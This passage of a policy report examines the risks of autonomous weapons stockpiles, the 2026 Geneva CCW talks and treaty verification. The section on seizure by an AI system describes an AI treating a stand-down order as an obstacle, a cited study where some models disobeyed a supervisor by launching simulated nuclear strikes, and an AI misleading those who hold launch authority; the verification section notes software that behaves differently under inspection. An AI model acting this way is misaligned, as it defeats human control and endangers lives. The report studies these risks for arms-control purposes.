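An enemy could achieve a similar result without a break-in by deceiving a weapon's sensors. If the software is allowed to launch on its own when it detects an attack, the enemy only has to fake one. Gallego warned the Pentagon of a similar danger. Codes don't prevent this because nobody forges an order. The simplest defence is to require a person to confirm the launch, although this delays the response to a real attack.

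### Seizure by a few people

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that small autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. An attacker using rifles needs many soldiers to kill many people. If autonomous weapons find their own victims, a few people could launch a million of them, and the death toll would depend only on how many weapons they could obtain. Russell adds that such weapons could select victims by traits such as age or ethnicity and leave buildings undamaged, which could make them more attractive than nuclear weapons. He helped make the 2017 short film *Slaughterbots*, which dramatises this argument.

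Published figures for existing systems give a rough idea of how much the number of people needed for a large attack has fallen. CSIS counts three to six people for each piloted strike, so 10,000 simultaneous strikes would take 30,000 to 60,000 people. In China's Atlas system, one operator can control 96 drones, so 105 operators could control 10,000. They would also need the crews of 209 launch vehicles, which would bring the total to hundreds of people.

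The number of people needed to use force matters because human soldiers can refuse orders. In August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha Group declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. A leader with autonomous weapons needs to persuade only the people who can launch them, rather than thousands of soldiers, many of whom might refuse to fire on a crowd.

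Refusal is an unreliable safeguard, however. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, refused to lead troops against protesters in Beijing, and the army replaced him and cleared the streets anyway. Fear and the desire for revenge, which software would not feel, have also led soldiers to carry out massacres that nobody ordered. Even so, a small chance of mutiny can deter a leader from giving the order, and it is hard to see what would replace that deterrent in a fleet of machines.

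To seize and use a stockpile, a small group would need weapons that can find people without an operator's help, the means to launch them, and enough time before anyone outside the group could intervene. The second condition is the hardest to meet today, because a small group would probably need help to launch many weapons. If two people could unpack, charge, arm and set out 20 drones an hour (an invented figure), they would need 500 hours, or about three weeks without a break, to prepare 10,000. To finish in five hours, they would need 198 more people.

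### Seizure by an AI system

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. An AI system taking control of weapons would be a case of misalignment. A program assigned to protect a base might treat an order to stand down as an obstacle to that task, even if it did not hate anyone or want power for its own sake.

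There is some experimental evidence for this kind of behaviour. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a 2025 study of 12 models, some of which disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching simulated nuclear strikes. They add that no method can yet reliably detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. Inspectors of AI systems have no equivalent of the radiation measurements that can identify a missile's type.

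To release real weapons, an AI system would have to act against its instructions, issue launch orders that the weapons accept, and find weapons ready to fire. The second condition is the least likely to be met, because a government would normally have to give the system that power. Governments might do so gradually. Software that assigns drones to targets might first suggest attacks, then launch them unless someone objects, and finally launch them on its own when the link to headquarters fails. The Soviet military considered letting its Perimeter nuclear system launch on its own in a similar way and, by most accounts, rejected the idea. An AI system without any launch authority could still mislead the people who have it, so separating the system from the launchers reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

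### What physical barriers can stop

All four routes depend on weapons that are ready to launch. Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that losing control of physical weapons does limited damage because they soon need fuel, ammunition and maintenance. They compare a single rogue weapon to an industrial accident. This is convincing for one weapon but much less so for 10,000 one-way attack drones, because each carries everything it needs for its only attack. The lack of resupply would only prevent a second wave. The worst possible outcome therefore depends on how many weapons are ready to launch, not on how many the country owns.

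| Barrier | How it helps | In an automated launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads stored apart | A drone launched by mistake does not explode | Disappears, because the warhead is already fitted |
| Launch crews | People must prepare each weapon and can notice a mistake or refuse | Mostly disappears, because a remote command can open the launcher |
| Batteries | A flat battery prevents a launch, and a charged one limits the flight | The launcher keeps batteries charged, so only the limit on flight time remains |
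| Range | Limits who can be hit | Remains, but depends on where the launcher stands |
| Mixed fleets | One fault or intrusion affects only some weapons | Disappears if all launchers obey the same command software |

Storing warheads separately from the drones is probably the most reliable barrier, because it works whatever caused the launch. If the explosive is in another building, a forged order, a software fault or a disloyal officer can launch only an unarmed drone. That drone can still injure someone it hits, but it cannot do much more.

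Crews are a weaker barrier than they look. They can stop a launch only if they have some reason to doubt the order, and a forged or mistaken order may look normal. They help most against such orders when preparation takes hours, because commanders have time to discover the error. Crews matter more when a small group tries to seize the weapons, since the group would need their cooperation.

Automated launchers remove much of this protection. In Operation Spiderweb in 2025, Ukraine hid drones in cabins on lorries and opened the roofs by remote control once the lorries were near Russian airfields. People directed that attack. But similar launchers filled with drones that choose their own targets would need no crew on site or remote pilots, so a false command could lead directly to an attack.

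How much a short range limits the harm from an unordered release depends on where the weapons are kept. Small drones of the kind the Pentagon tested at 10 and 15 kilometres could not start a war from a depot in the middle of the United States, but they could kill people who live nearby. The same drones in launchers on a disputed border could reach another country's soldiers within minutes.

Armies can keep some weapons less ready than others. Interceptors may have only seconds to stop an incoming drone, so they have to stay armed, and they usually do less harm than attack drones if they fire by mistake. Attack drones can normally wait, so a country could store their warheads separately and accept a delay of some hours before using them. The delay would matter little to a country far from its enemies, but Taiwan might lose its depots to Chinese missiles in the first hours of a war, before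 its crews had fitted the warheads.

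## The Geneva negotiations on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and none stops a country from keeping armed drones ready in automated launchers. Governments have discussed new rules in Geneva since 2014. In September 2026 their experts agreed on the possible elements of an agreement, and in November a conference gave them two more years to develop one. The conference did not decide whether the result should be legally binding.

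### A forum that works by consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Governments adopted it in 1980, and its protocols cover particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal.

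Informal meetings began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts has led the work since 2017. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that the group agreed on some principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The group could not agree on whether new rules were needed. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 avoided that question by asking only for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature".

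Geith (2026), in *Lowest Common Denominator*, finds that concessions have not brought states' positions together in Geneva, because several great powers consistently oppose new rules while weaker states form coalitions to press for them. Negotiators who need consensus are usually expected to make concessions until they agree.

The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* cites the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, adopted before their use became widespread, as an earlier success. But that was probably an easier case, because few armies relied on blinding lasers, whereas Ukraine and Russia use drones every day and the Pentagon wants hundreds of thousands of them.

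### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The experts finished in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists their final report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. It is not binding, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* notes. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, outlined the agreed elements at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*:

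- a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems;
- a statement that the laws of war apply to them, with related prohibitions;
- a requirement for control and human judgment;
- measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, so that people can understand its use and likely effects;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

According to Lundgren and Wood, the description covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention "in a way that results in loss of life". The GGE on LAWS's earlier draft, *Rolling text* (2025), also required all three abilities. Some states, including India and Japan, had insisted on "identify" so that the text would not cover guided missiles. A simple contact mine does not identify anything, so it probably falls outside the description. The CAPTOR mine, which could tell a submarine from a surface ship by its sound,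 is more likely to fall within it.

States also disagreed about the condition on loss of life. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal", while most states feared the word would exempt weapons that only injured people or damaged property. Lundgren and Wood think the agreed description is still too broad, because even a weapon designed to attack only equipment can kill people if debris from its target falls on them. This breadth is useful for stockpiles, because a government could not exempt an attack drone just by saying it was built to hit vehicles.

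On the last day, in den Bosch put an interpretation on the record, according to a transcript published by the United Nations. Under this interpretation, whether a weapon fits the description depends on what it can do, not what it was designed for. A weapon falls outside the description if it attacks a specific group of targets that people have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. If people choose only a category and the software picks objects within it, the weapon is autonomous.

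A drone sent to look for propane tanks somewhere in a city would count as autonomous under this test. The chair's interpretation, like the American directive, does not settle whether drones may still hunt a formation after it has scattered.

The prohibitions mostly restate existing law. The draft of July 2026 would have banned the use of any weapon whose effects could not be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text keeps restrictions on systems that cannot comply with those laws. Such systems were already illegal to use, and Turkey stated for the record that the text creates no new obligations.

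The agreed requirement for human involvement is looser than campaigners wanted. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch had urged delegates to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control". American and Turkish diplomats instead spoke of "control and human judgment" when discussing the text, and Italy's representative said that people could exercise them directly or indirectly. A commander who sets a drone's search area before launch might therefore satisfy the requirement, much as under the American directive.

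### What the last session removed

The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had removed several safeguards from the draft. According to Fakti.bg's summary of the report, the two delegations worked in closed session for about 15 hours, each with about ten lawyers. They deleted requirements for weapons to be predictable and reliable and for users to consider ethics. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that they also deleted a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. Fakti.bg describes this requirement as covering only certain military targets.

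The table compares earlier drafts with the result, using accounts from Human Rights Watch, the ICRC and delegates at the UN meetings.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Weapons must be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | References removed |
| Ethics | Human oversight covers ethical considerations | References removed |
| Targets and mission | Only a person may change them | Limit left for later talks |
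| Design and development | Covered | References removed |
| Applicable law | All relevant international law | Only the laws of war |

Some earlier cuts had another explanation. On 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch, dropped a paragraph that, according to Austria, had covered manufacturing. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations would not accept "shall", because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had.

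The ban on indiscriminate attacks still applies to unpredictable weapons, even though the requirements for predictability and reliability were dropped. But a reliability requirement would have given reviewers something to test before a weapon went into service. Traceability would have helped investigators after an attack such as the one in Zaporizhzhia.

### The arguments over new rules

The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough, as bdnews24 (2026) reports. Russia's delegate told the September meeting that there was no convincing case for more restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes.

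The American delegation argued that the experts needed more time because they had not agreed in detail on how existing rules apply, or on when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. It proposed several more years of work, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. India also wanted a long mandate and warned against stigmatising new technology.

Supporters of a treaty reply that more discussion will not settle these disagreements. Austria's delegate warned that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. The cases of Ukraine and Russia support this objection. Ukraine requires a person to select each target, while Russia launches drones that nobody can contact. Yet both governments could claim to keep weapons under human control.

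The American point about time is fair for technical questions, such as how to test software that changes every week. It is less convincing as a reason to leave the legal status of the rules open, because governments could promise to negotiate a treaty before settling its details.

The ICRC does not want to ban all autonomous weapons. Its proposals have two parts:

1. Ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people.
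2. Restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale of use.

The ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons to target people covers systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and those whose target profiles represent people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, particularly on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

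Other autonomous weapons would be allowed to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank remains a military object, whereas a bus may become a lawful target when it carries soldiers and return to being civilian once they leave. The Harpy could meet this rule if its users stored only military radar signals in it. The "Terminator" mode that Ukraine reportedly tested near Bakhmut would break the rule if it targeted soldiers. A drone trained to attack petrol stations would also break it.

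Such a rule would also prohibit some lawful and useful attacks. An army could not send autonomous drones after civilian lorries carrying ammunition, although a pilot could still attack them. The ICRC's position is persuasive on soldiers, because they can surrender. For vehicles, the case depends more on where the drone searches and for how long.

### The UN vote and the November compromise

In October 2026 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the resolution calling for negotiations. 163 states voted in favour and five voted against, including the United States and Russia. General Assembly votes do not require consensus, but this vote could not force the CCW to negotiate.

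The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for their Seventh Review Conference, a meeting held every five years. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Support for binding negotiations had been growing. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) put the figure by November at nearly 100, and LB.ua put it at more than 100. LB.ua also reports that Ukraine supported or was open to a protocol and that Russia had slowed the talks.

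The delegates reached a compromise early on 21 November. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument instead. The experts have two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews.

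Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The decision fell short of Secretary-General António Guterres's call for a treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

The critics have good reason to doubt that two years will be enough, because the same governments can block a treaty in 2028 and the experts have already spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years. But the mandate is more than another round of talks, since it calls for an instrument and starts from a text that every party has accepted.

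Supporters could instead take the issue to the General Assembly or negotiate a treaty outside the UN, as Bruun and colleagues note states did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September against leaving the CCW, because separate processes could deepen divisions. A treaty without Russia, the United States and China would have little direct effect on those countries, whose drone programmes are among the most important.

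### Would the proposals limit stockpiles?

The Geneva talks have concentrated on how armies use autonomous weapons. The 1997 Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines is much stricter about owning the weapons it covers.

| Activity | Experts' text, 2026 | ICRC proposals | Ottawa Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Must comply with the laws of war | Banned against people, restricted against objects | Banned |
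| Development | References removed | Banned for weapons that target people, restricted for others | Banned |
| Possession | No limit in the chair's outline | No separate ban | Banned, except for a few mines kept for training |
| Numbers in store | No limit in the chair's outline | No limit | Zero, with the same exception |
| Existing stocks | No duty to destroy them in the chair's outline | No duty to destroy them | Destruction within four years |

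A limit on use can discourage purchases, since a government has less reason to buy a weapon it is not allowed to use. But it works poorly for drones with several modes. An army could buy 100,000 drones for lawful attacks on tanks and keep software for hunting people ready in case of war. It would break the limit only when it sent the drones out to hunt people. The ICRC's ban on development would apply earlier, when engineers wrote the software, but it might not require a country to give up drones it already had.

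Armenia regretted that the draft of 3 September did not cover transfers. Without a rule on transfers, a country could sell drones to a buyer with weaker controls, and an armed group could then acquire them.

The chair's interpretation covers only some software-convertible drones. A drone that already has an autonomous mode meets the description even if its operators always choose targets themselves. This is stricter than the American directive, under which intended use can exempt a drone from senior review. A piloted drone without the necessary software would not meet the description until someone installed an update, possibly shortly before an attack.

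The experts did not agree on legal reviews for modified systems, as both France and the United States acknowledged. That leaves a gap when an update turns a stock of piloted drones into autonomous ones. A rule could require a new review whenever an update let a drone select targets, search for new types of target or continue without a link to its operator. Governments would still review their own weapons, but they could no longer treat such an update as routine maintenance.

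None of this deals directly with weapons released without an order. The group's 2019 principles ask states to consider physical security and protection against hacking when they develop or acquire such weapons. An earlier draft of the 2026 text also included the ability to deactivate a weapon, which could stop some accidental attacks. But neither measure requires launch codes, separate warheads or a person at the launcher.

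### What happened when states banned anti-personnel mines

The Ottawa Convention took effect in 1999. Its members may not use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and they have destroyed more than 55 million. Each member reports every year on its remaining stock and the mines it has destroyed. Members can ask one another for explanations and send a fact-finding mission if the answers do not satisfy them.

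The Mine Ban Treaty shows that governments can agree to give up weapons they already own. But Russia, China, India and the United States never joined, and not every member has fully complied. Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline for destroying its stockpile and still had more than three million mines when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022.

Five members that border Russia have since left the treaty: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, and Finland and Poland in early 2026. They said the threat from Russia had changed their security needs. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the text has no provision for suspension and a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war.

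These withdrawals suggest that countries are most likely to abandon a ban when they feel threatened by a neighbour that has not accepted it. Ukraine might face the same problem with a treaty on autonomous drones if Russia stayed out. Still, the mine ban had practical effects even in countries that later left. Finland had destroyed about a million mines, which it cannot replace quickly.

Eliminating autonomous drones would have a similar effect if governments destroyed the aircraft. If they deleted only the software, they could restore it from a copy within hours. A four-year disarmament deadline would then mean little, because a country could rearm before other governments could respond.

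### How anyone could check

Anti-personnel mines are easy to recognise, and observers can watch soldiers blow up a stockpile, but few governments would let inspectors read a drone's code. Turkey said during the September talks that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data.

Inspectors could verify some things without reading the code. They could record a digital fingerprint of an approved program and later check whether a sample of drones still carried the same version. A match would show that the program on those drones was unchanged, but not what it did or whether the owner had another version ready. Inspectors could also watch trials in which a drone lost its link and see whether it landed or looked for a new target, but a dishonest owner could write software that behaved differently during the trial.

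After a drone attack, a surviving flight log could show whether the drone had broken a limit on its use. But the drone's owner could alter any copy sent back, so outside investigators would need a log protected from tampering or independent evidence from the scene. The American proposal for voluntary exchanges might help governments understand one another's procedures, but each government could choose what to reveal.

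Physical limits would be easier to check. A treaty could cap the number of automated launchers in a border region or require armies to store attack-drone warheads in separate buildings. Inspectors could see whether a drone had a warhead fitted without knowing how it selected its targets. The United States and Russia accepted similar checks for nuclear weapons under the New START treaty, which let inspectors count the warheads on selected missiles.

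Small drones would be much harder to monitor because there are so many and soldiers can hide them almost anywhere. Inspections would work best for large attack drones and vehicle-mounted launchers, which are easier to find and can release many weapons quickly.
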